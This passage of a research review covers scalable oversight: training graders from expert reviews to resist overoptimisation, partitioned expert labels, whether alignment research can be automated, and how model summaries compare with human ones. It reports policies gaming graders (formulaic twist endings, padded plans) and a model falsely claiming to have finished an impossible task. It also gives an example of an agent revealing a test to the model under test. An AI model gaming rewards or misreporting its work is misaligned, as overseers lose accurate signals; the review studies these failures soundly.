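3. The policy trains for 50 steps on the grader's scores.
4. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If its average score has not clearly fallen, training continues. If it has, the process starts again from step 1.

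As an invented example, suppose the grader scores surprise endings too highly. The policy learns to end every story by revealing that the narrator is dead, and the grader's scores rise while the expert's fall. In new reviews, the expert complains that the endings are unearned, and the next rubric includes an instruction to mark them down. The researchers stop training as soon as the expert's score falls because they found overoptimisation hard to reverse.

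When the researchers fine-tuned the grader, they trained it to write the expert's reviews and scores itself. The fine-tuned graders were harder to exploit, so the researchers collected new reviews at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

### Results by method

| How the grader learned | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's instructions only | 8% | 39% |
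| Rubrics in the prompt | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Five reviewed examples in the prompt | Largely ineffective | Largely ineffective |
| Reviewed examples for each separate topic or proposal | About 35%, with about 5,000 expert samples | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on full reviews, fewer samples | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
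| Fine-tuning on full reviews, more samples | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The percentages are PGR, and the savings are relative to training directly on the expert's scores. Even the unaided graders in the first row needed some help from the expert, which scored the policy every 50 to 100 steps so that the researchers could stop training at the peak.

Rubrics helped with the stories, but nearly all the benefit came from the first round. Ye and Benton think that once a policy has trained against a grader, changes to the prompt can do less and less to correct the grader's judgement. For the plans, rubrics evidently did no better than the unaided grader. The difference between 35% and 39% means little because the researchers ran each method only once or twice.

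The rubric method used about 3,000 expert samples for the stories, although each rubric drew on only ten reviews. Most of the samples went into comparing rubrics and checking for overoptimisation. A project with human experts would need as many samples, since it would also require checks for when to stop optimising.

Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more reviews to start with. Training on only a small number made the story grader agree less with the expert, and the lightest version began with 3,000. The reported ratios imply that recovering 80% of the gap took roughly 7,500 reviews in all. If reading and reviewing a story took half an hour, that would be 3,750 hours of work. A large company could manage this, but it is a lot of time to ask of experts.

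Fresh reviews also seem to matter. Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch against the story grader from each successive round. Training against the second- and third-round graders recovered the whole gap, but training against the first-round grader, which had trained only on reviews of the untrained policy's stories, did not. The later graders had trained on more reviews as well as newer ones, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

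### Written reviews against scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story grader only on the expert's scores, using as much data as the most expensive fine-tuning runs. In every round, the policy overoptimised against the grader within 200 steps. New scores restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but the policy soon learned to exploit it in other ways.

An expert's review connects the score to particular faults in a story. A grader cannot learn from a score of 62 alone whether the expert disliked the dialogue or the ending. It may instead learn to predict the score from something that tends to accompany good stories, such as unusual vocabulary, and a policy can easily produce more of that.

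However, the grader trained on reviews also wrote a critique before giving its score, while the one trained on scores gave a number directly. Some of the advantage may therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the information in the expert's reviews.

In another test, the researchers trained the grader without the expert's scores. They gave it a story with the expert's written feedback and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the feedback, then trained the grader to write the remaining ones without seeing the feedback. This recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as when the grader also received the expert's scores. This method would suit human experts who can explain what is wrong with a story but find it hard to say whether it deserves 62 or 67.

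Earlier methods used written feedback to train the policy itself. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* describes one that needs only a small amount of human-written feedback, with early tests on summaries and programs. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, trained a policy to write outputs that fit a given piece of feedback, so that a user could later ask for outputs that deserve praise. On summaries, this method performed as well as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm while using 20% of the samples. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds rounds in which the policy is asked for outputs that deserve praise, gets new feedback on them and learns from those that were not praised. Unlike these methods, Ye and Benton's reduces a review to a number, but its grader can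 score any number of new outputs between reviews.

### Choosing which outputs to review

Ye and Benton tried three ways of choosing, from a pool of about 100 outputs, the ones whose reviews went into the grader's prompt. They picked outputs at random, outputs that the grader scored very differently on repeated attempts, or outputs on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. No method led to higher agreement between the grader and the expert than the others.

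By contrast, selection contributed to the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported with simulated comparisons. Their algorithm had far more opportunity to benefit from selection because it chose thousands of pairs and trained the reward model on each one. Ye and Benton selected only five to ten reviews for each prompt, and two prompts written from the same reviews could differ more in quality than the selection methods did on average. They did not test selection for fine-tuning, where it might matter more.

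Choosing reviews by how much the expert and the grader disagree would not have saved any expert time, because the expert must first score all 100 outputs to reveal the disagreements. It only helps decide which reviews to fit into a prompt.

### Predicting whether a grader is safe to train against

Training against a bad grader wastes computing time and can ruin the policy, so developers would like to test a grader beforehand. Ye and Benton measured how well its scores followed the expert's on several outputs for the same prompt. They used the *advantage* of each output, which is its score minus the average score for that prompt. Suppose the policy writes four stories about a lighthouse (invented scores):

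| Story | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Grader's score | Grader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +10 | 80 | +10 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 40 | −10 | 70 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 60 | −10 |

The correlation between the two columns of advantages is the average of their products, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The products average 100/4 = 25, and each standard deviation is √50, so the correlation is 25/50 = 0.5. Ye and Benton averaged this correlation over many prompts. The grader's scores are 20 points higher overall, but this does not matter because the policy only learns which stories are better than others on the same topic.

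The measure has a mathematical justification. In a small step of training, the probability of each output changes roughly in proportion to the grader's advantage. The expert's average score should then change by:

change in expert's score ≈ η · average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

Here η is the step size. In the example, the average is (60 × 10 − 50 × 10)/4 = 25, which is positive, so training on the grader's scores should also raise the expert's scores.

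The correlation was useful for choosing between similar graders, such as two with different rubrics, since the one with the higher correlation usually led to better stories. A positive correlation was a much less reliable sign that the expert's score would rise. In later rounds of training with rubrics, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's score fell. Some graders with examples in their prompts had a high correlation but were overoptimised more quickly than graders with rubrics. A more detailed estimate, which used the actual changes to the policy's parameters, nearly always predicted improvement, even while the expert's score was falling.

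Ye and Benton suggest that stories can get worse much more suddenly than they get better, for instance when the policy becomes incoherent or writes far too much. The correlation also describes only the policy's current outputs. If one story in 200 has a fault that the grader rewards, the fault barely affects the correlation, but training can make it common. Measuring the correlation precisely takes about 1,000 expert samples, so frequent checks would use up much of the saving.

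### Plans judged by human experts

The expert model in these experiments both wrote the reviews and measured the results. A PGR of 100% therefore means the expert scored the outputs as highly as those of a model trained directly on its scores. It doesn't show that people would enjoy the stories or learn more from the proposed experiments. Haiku and the expert are also both Claude models, and shared preferences may be one reason the unaided grader did so much better on plans than on stories. Ye and Benton suggest instead that a more capable model needs less guidance.

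For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues had human experts judge research plans. A language model extracted a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each of several thousand published papers. The model being trained, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, wrote a plan for each goal without access to the rubric. A fixed copy of the original model then scored the plan against the rubric. A plan earned credit for an item only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The researchers penalised plans over a length limit because early versions of the trained model had scored higher by writing more.

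Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans. They preferred the trained policy's plan to the original model's for 70% of the goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. Their judgments are better evidence than a model's approval, and no expert had to review anything during training. But nobody tested the plans by carrying them out, which Goel and colleagues consider impractical for most open-ended questions.

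Rubrics taken from papers can reward a policy for repeating the goal. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, the goal asks for a fully automated system that handles many tools, and several rubric items only check that the plan includes these features. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by writing the question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its methods and experiments. They report that 3.7% of their criteria leak into the question, compared with 11.9 to 34.1% in existing datasets. Models trained on their data won 58.1% of three-way comparisons, against 28.2% for models trained on another set of science rubrics.

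### When each expert knows only part of the answer

All these methods require an expert who can judge the whole output, but in some fields nobody can. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from judgements that only rule out an answer.

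Their method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers choose a specialist at random and ask whether the option in that specialist's field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

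Suppose there are K options and the model's accuracy is A. When the model is right, it never chooses the option that the specialist has ruled out. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, so the chance that the specialist ruled out that particular one is 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, then:

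1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1)

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, if a model answers 300 four-option questions and chooses the ruled-out option 30 times, q is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. A model with 70% accuracy would get 90 questions wrong, and about a third of those answers, or 30, should be options that specialists have ruled out.

A label that rules out one option is worth less than the correct answer. To estimate accuracy equally precisely, the researchers need this many times more of them:

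1 + (K − 2)/A

This is about 3.9 with four options and 70% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy. The method therefore becomes expensive when there are many specialists and the model is often wrong, which is also when developers are least likely to have the correct answers.

On medical exam questions, Yin and colleagues estimated accuracy at 92.9% from 300 labels giving the correct answer and 92.7% from 300 labels ruling out an option. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19.4% from correct answers and 10.8% from ruled-out options, and the 10.8% estimate had a margin of error of more than 16 points. They got steadier results by combining both kinds of label and giving more weight to the more precise estimate. They also used ruled-out options to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise several model calls, and the resulting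 systems did better than ones designed by hand.

Yin and colleagues generated all the labels from known answers, so they did not test how reliable real specialists would be. The formula would multiply any mistakes. If specialists wrongly ruled out the correct answer in 2% of their "no" labels, the estimate in the four-option example would fall from 70% to about 66%. The method also needs a list of possible answers, which a story or a research plan does not have. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems could be turned into a choice from a list. When a large online service fails, for instance, the engineers for each component can say whether the fault is in their part.

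### Would these methods work for research?

In Ye and Benton's experiments, the expert's judgement is correct by definition. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this assumption fails for important parts of alignment research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next AI system is safe. They argue that the resulting safety assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if no agent tries to deceive anyone.

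They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success, and they distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well, such as writing, from those on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Progress on stories would therefore be weak evidence of progress on harder judgements, such as what a set of experiments implies about how an AI system will behave once people depend on it. Researchers cannot safely answer that question by releasing a dangerous system and watching what happens, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how strong that evidence is.

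If reviewers reliably miss certain errors, training a model for their approval removes only the errors they notice. Some of the remaining errors may be unlike human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that it is being tested.

Even correct studies can lead to a wrong conclusion if people combine them badly. Suppose, for illustration, that ten studies each suggest a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten are misleading about once in ten million cases. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 20% chance of being false, all ten are misleading 20% of the time. Studies by copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions like this, and reviewers may not know which ones they share.

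Other sciences have often recovered from such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and a new theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this process, because the experiment that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous system. Griffin similarly suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment research may have few tasks where people can safely try something and observe the outcome.

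Bowkis and colleagues see two possible approaches, easy-to-hard generalisation and task decomposition, but neither is ready. Developers can confirm that a skill learned on easier tasks has transferred to a harder task only if they can judge the harder task. If they split a hard judgement into parts, some parts will still need expert judgement, and someone will have to work out how the answers depend on each other.

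The argument is more convincing for the final safety decision than for everyday research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith observes that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Ye and Benton's plans are of this kind. Each describes a week of work that someone could carry out, so developers could run a random sample and see whether they learned more from the plans with high scores. Running the plans would take far longer than reading them, but it would give a gold judgement that does not depend on the expert's taste.

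Readers raised other objections in reply to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary on LessWrong. One expects people to notice that AI-generated research is unreliable and give it less weight, so that millions of AI-generated papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of papers by humans would. The main harm would then be lost productivity rather than false confidence. This is plausible, but it requires people to discount the research by about the right amount, and they could still count ten related studies as ten separate pieces of evidence. Another reader, who tests physical AI systems, argues that part of the problem is easier to supervise because engineers can measure whether tests have covered the relevant situations, but accepts that this does not solve the problem of related evidence.

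Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often reviewers miss errors in AI research compared with human research. Several of their examples are failures that people did catch, such as GPT-5.5 falsely claiming to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. They propose testing their argument on research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers would have the results, but the training data would not include them, so the test could measure how often agents reach the wrong conclusion and how often human reviewers accept it.

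## How recent models' summaries are measured against human-written ones

In 2021, about one in twenty of the book summaries from Wu and colleagues' best model matched the average rating of human-written ones. Two years later, Pu, Gao and Wan found that people preferred models' summaries of various texts to human ones, and concluded that conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. In 2026, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*.

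Showing that a model summarises as well as a person takes more than a preference for its summaries. Judges who know the source should also find that the model's summaries contain no more errors than the human ones and leave out no more of what matters. The human summaries should come from capable writers who had the same instructions as the model.

### Four ways to score a summary

Suppose that in a short story, Nora sells the family boat to pay her brother Tom's debts but never tells him. Tom thinks she kept the money and leaves town. Ten years later he finds the receipts, but Nora has died. Here are two summaries:

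- **A:** "Nora gives up the family boat to rescue her brother Tom from debt. Tom leaves town, but ten years later he learns the truth, and Nora forgives him."
- **B:** "Nora sells the boat. This pays Tom's debts. Tom thinks she kept the money. He leaves town."

A reader who doesn't know the story will probably prefer A, which reads better and has a satisfying ending. But that ending, in which Nora forgives someone, is wrong because she is dead by then.

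To measure faithfulness, researchers split each summary into short claims and check them against the source. Four of A's five claims are true (the sale, the debts, the departure and the discovery), so it scores 80%. All four of B's claims are true, so it scores 100%, although people would probably prefer A.

B also leaves out the ending, but this does not affect its faithfulness score. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as faithful even if it omits details. Researchers therefore measure coverage separately, for example by listing the important events and counting how many appear in the summary. If the story has six important events, A and B each include four.

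A model can also get a high faithfulness score by copying. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found that the model LongT5 scored higher than the human-written abstracts of biomedical articles. In LongT5's summaries, 87% of the two-word sequences came straight from the article, compared with 54% in the human abstracts.

Another method is to ask questions that someone must answer from the summary alone. If the question were what became of Nora, a reader of A would give a wrong answer and a reader of B would have none. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) describes automatic versions in which one model writes the questions and another answers them twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the share of answers that match. It depends on the skill of both models,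 and the method works better for facts stated in the text than for facts a reader has to infer. With famous books, the answering model may also answer correctly without the summary, as GPT-3 did in Wu and colleagues' tests.

### Checking claims with people who had read the books

Only someone who has read a novel can reliably check claims about it. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read recent books for pleasure, so they didn't have to pay for the reading. Nearly all of the 26 books came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

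Five models summarised each book in pieces and merged the results, much as in the 2021 experiment. GPT-4 then split each summary into about 24 claims. The annotator marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where possible. They also commented on each summary as a whole. Annotators earned $200 for checking five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours, so checking all 130 summaries cost $5,200, or $40 each.

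| Model | Tokens read at once | Faithful claims | Unfaithful claims | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 2% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 11% | 65% |

Claude's summaries still averaged about two claims each that were not fully faithful, and annotators approved every claim in only four of the 130 summaries. The models read very different amounts of text at once, so the table does not rank them under equal conditions. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo had equal shares of faithful claims despite this difference.

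Most false claims were about events or about the state of a character or relationship. In one summary of the novel *Divine Rivals*, a father pressures his son to join the family business, but in the novel he bribes people to get his son his dream job. About half of the false claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, not by a sentence that contradicts them.

The most serious omissions were key events, which were missing from between a third and two thirds of each model's summaries. Annotators also found that summaries left out important details, relationships, themes and sometimes whole characters. At least a fifth of Claude's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book.

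Kim and colleagues included no human-written summaries, so their results do not show whether people would have made fewer errors. All five models are also now old.

### Newer tests on whole books

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested coverage at different levels of detail in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*. They split 16 recent novels into passages of about 4,000 tokens. For each passage, GPT-4o listed a central theme, supporting ideas and specific details, then wrote questions about them. The tested models received the whole book and answered each question with a short summary.

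In their summaries of books, six models from 2024 included 76 to 95% of the themes, 43 to 64% of the supporting ideas and only 11 to 38% of the details. A good summary leaves out many details, so the low share of details is not necessarily a fault. But the models missed more details from the middle of a book than from its beginning or end, which is harder to justify.

On questions about the plot, the share of faithful sentences ranged from 45% for GPT-4o mini to 63% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures are not comparable with the much higher ones in *FABLES*. Deng and colleagues judged whole sentences, which can fail because of a single wrong detail. They also checked each sentence only against the passage that the question came from, so a true statement about another chapter might have counted as false.

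In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared what models and people include when summarising novels. They took Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels and had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarise the same books. Another model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, which showed how much space each summary gave to each part of the novel.

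The models gave more weight to the endings than Wikipedia's writers did. Kim and colleagues' annotators had noticed the same tendency in models two years earlier. Gemini's summaries averaged 696 tokens, the human-written ones 990, and GPT-5.4's 1,187.

This comparison measures emphasis rather than quality, and a different emphasis is not always worse. The matching was also imperfect, with an F1 of 80 out of 100 against human annotations of four novels. Still, the comparison reveals a difference that a reader who sees only one summary could easily miss.

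### Direct comparisons with human writers

In the largest of the recent comparisons, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 against the human summaries in five existing datasets. The source texts were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 items, three crowd workers ranked the six summaries without knowing who had written them. They also rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness.

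The workers ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90% of cases, depending on the model. The human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude led by 0.13 to 0.25 points on coherence. The human summaries were also shorter relative to the source, so a preference for longer summaries cannot explain why the workers ranked them higher. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with newly written human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew.

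Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favoured models because an overall preference mixes fluency with content. But their own workers also preferred the human summaries overall. Rating each quality separately may have drawn the workers' attention to content. The human writers may also have been better, since some were editors and subject experts rather than Reddit users writing TL;DRs for free.

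The study also used four automatic methods to check claims against outside sources, and the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' (on a scale from 0 to 1). The result partly depends on what counts as an error. The human texts for the scientific papers were news articles, whose writers often add background. These articles scored below the models' average when Liu and colleagues checked them only against the paper, but their scores recovered when true background counted as correct. A web search might also find the published human summary itself, which would appear to confirm its own claims.

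In medicine, the gap between experts and the best model was smaller. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compared experts' summaries of clinical research with those by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Evaluators chose the expert's summary as the best of the four in 26 of 50 cases. On scales up to 10, experts and Sonnet scored almost the same for correctness (9.14 and 9.12) and the same for conciseness. Experts scored higher than Sonnet for completeness (8.86 and 8.40) and usefulness (8.14 and 7.34).

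None of these differences between the experts and Sonnet was statistically significant, but with so few cases, this does not show that the two were equally good. The difference in usefulness had a p-value of 0.057, so a larger study might well confirm it.

Models also did worse than people at summarising researchers' interests from their publications. In *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025), experts rated the human-written profiles higher on every quality, including accuracy and completeness. The models' profiles left out important information and included too much technical detail.

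Automatic metrics can rank human-written summaries above or below models' summaries, depending on the reference text. *Not too long do read* (2025) examined very short summaries of scientific papers, many of which had several human-written summaries. The human-written summaries scored highest on ROUGE and two similar measures when compared with another researcher's summary, but lowest when compared with the paper's abstract, because the human writers had reworded the content more than the models had.

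### When human judges disagree

Human judgement is the standard in most of these comparisons, but researchers often collect it in ways that others can't repeat. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words. In 73% of them, nobody judged any of the long summaries. Of the 44 papers with human judgements, only two released the raw data, nine gave details of the instructions or the interface, and 12 reported how often the judges agreed. Twenty papers described human evaluation as slow, difficult and expensive.

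Careful readers also disagree about summaries for good reasons. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a story in which a "strange figure" takes someone away. A model's summary describes this as an abduction by aliens. Many readers accept that as the obvious meaning, while others point out that the story never mentions aliens.

To find out whether models cause such disagreements, Subbiah and colleagues had three graduate students summarise 15 stories. Three annotators then judged whether each claim was faithful. All three agreed on 76% of the claims in the students' summaries and 73% in the models' summaries, a difference that was not statistically significant. Annotators therefore disagree even when people write the summaries, and a model that scores a point or two below a person on faithfulness may not be any worse.

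High agreement can also be misleading. In *FABLES*, second readers of two books agreed with the original annotators on 91% of 115 claims. But most claims were faithful, so two people who approved most of them would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.62, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 77% of the claims by chance alone. The annotators' actual agreement covered only about 62% of the gap between that figure and perfect agreement.

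Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing who judges. Liu and colleagues admitted 167 of 787 applicants, requiring their ratings to resemble those of experts, and later excluded anyone whose ratings drifted too far from the other workers'. This removes careless judges but may also remove careful ones who interpret a summary unusually.

### Smaller units and partial checks

Krishna and colleagues had annotators judge each clause of a summary separately, and scored the summary by the share of clauses that the source supports. Suppose two people read a 20-clause summary with one serious error and one doubtful statement. If they each give an overall score out of 100, one might give 60 because of the serious error and the other 85. If they judge each clause instead, one might reject two clauses and the other only one, so the scores would be 90 and 95.

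Judging individual clauses reduced the typical spread between annotators from 18.5 points to 6.8 on summaries of science-fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 on summaries of biomedical articles. The ranking of the systems stayed the same, but fewer judgements would be enough to establish it. The disadvantage is that every clause counts equally, so naming the wrong murderer lowers a summary's score no more than getting the colour of a coat wrong.

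Judging every clause takes a long time, so Krishna and colleagues tested what happens if each annotator judges only a random half. The scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.89 with the full scores, which means about 94% of pairs of summaries stayed in the same order. But the scores varied more between annotators, so a partial check is better for ranking many summaries than for deciding whether to trust a particular one.

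The sample of clauses should be random, because errors may cluster. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* that faithfulness usually fell towards the end of long summaries by small models from 2024. In human-written summaries, it dipped in the middle and then recovered. An annotator who checked only the first half of each summary would therefore have overestimated the models' faithfulness.

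Krishna and colleagues also tried highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause. This helped only when the summary was mostly correct or copied much of its wording from the source. A false claim may have no matching sentence to highlight.

Subbiah and colleagues had a model reword ambiguous claims to stay closer to the story, for example by replacing "aliens" with "strange figures". Annotators' agreement rose by 21 percentage points. The reworded summary is no longer the one under test, so the researchers use the amount of rewording as a score for the original.

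### Automatic judges on long texts

Human checking costs $40 per summary, which is too expensive to repeat throughout a model's development. Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could do it, using 723 claims about seven books. Annotators had marked 69 of the claims as unfaithful, so a judge that approved everything would be right 90% of the time but catch no unfaithful claims. The best judge, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its input, had an F1 of 0.96 for faithful claims but only 0.58 for unfaithful ones. With the same input, GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.39 for unfaithful claims.

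Deng and colleagues got much better results by giving the judge less to read. They compared its verdicts on whether sentences were faithful with those of three experts:

| Judge | Text supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole book | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | Relevant passage | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | Relevant passage | 64.3% |
| Crowd workers, majority of three | Relevant passage | 67.8% |

The whole-book figure comes from an existing evaluation method, whose prompt may also explain some of the difference. The crowd workers' result is a reason not to treat human judgement as the gold standard by default.

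Newer models judged summaries well on average in Liu and colleagues' study. Each of the five models ranked summaries written by people and by the other four models. They placed the human summary above a given model's in 70 to 95% of cases, close to the crowd workers' 66 to 90%. This agreement about which writers are better does not show that the models can find a particular false claim, an ability a developer would need to correct a summary or reward an accurate one.

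Deng and colleagues' judge also had the rare advantage of being given the right passage, which the researchers knew because they had written the question from it. Claims in an ordinary book summary are not labelled with their source passages, and a claim about how a friendship changes may depend on twenty chapters. Several of Kim and colleagues' annotators had the same difficulty with broad claims. They could tell at once whether a claim about a theme was true, but the only adequate evidence would have been the whole book.
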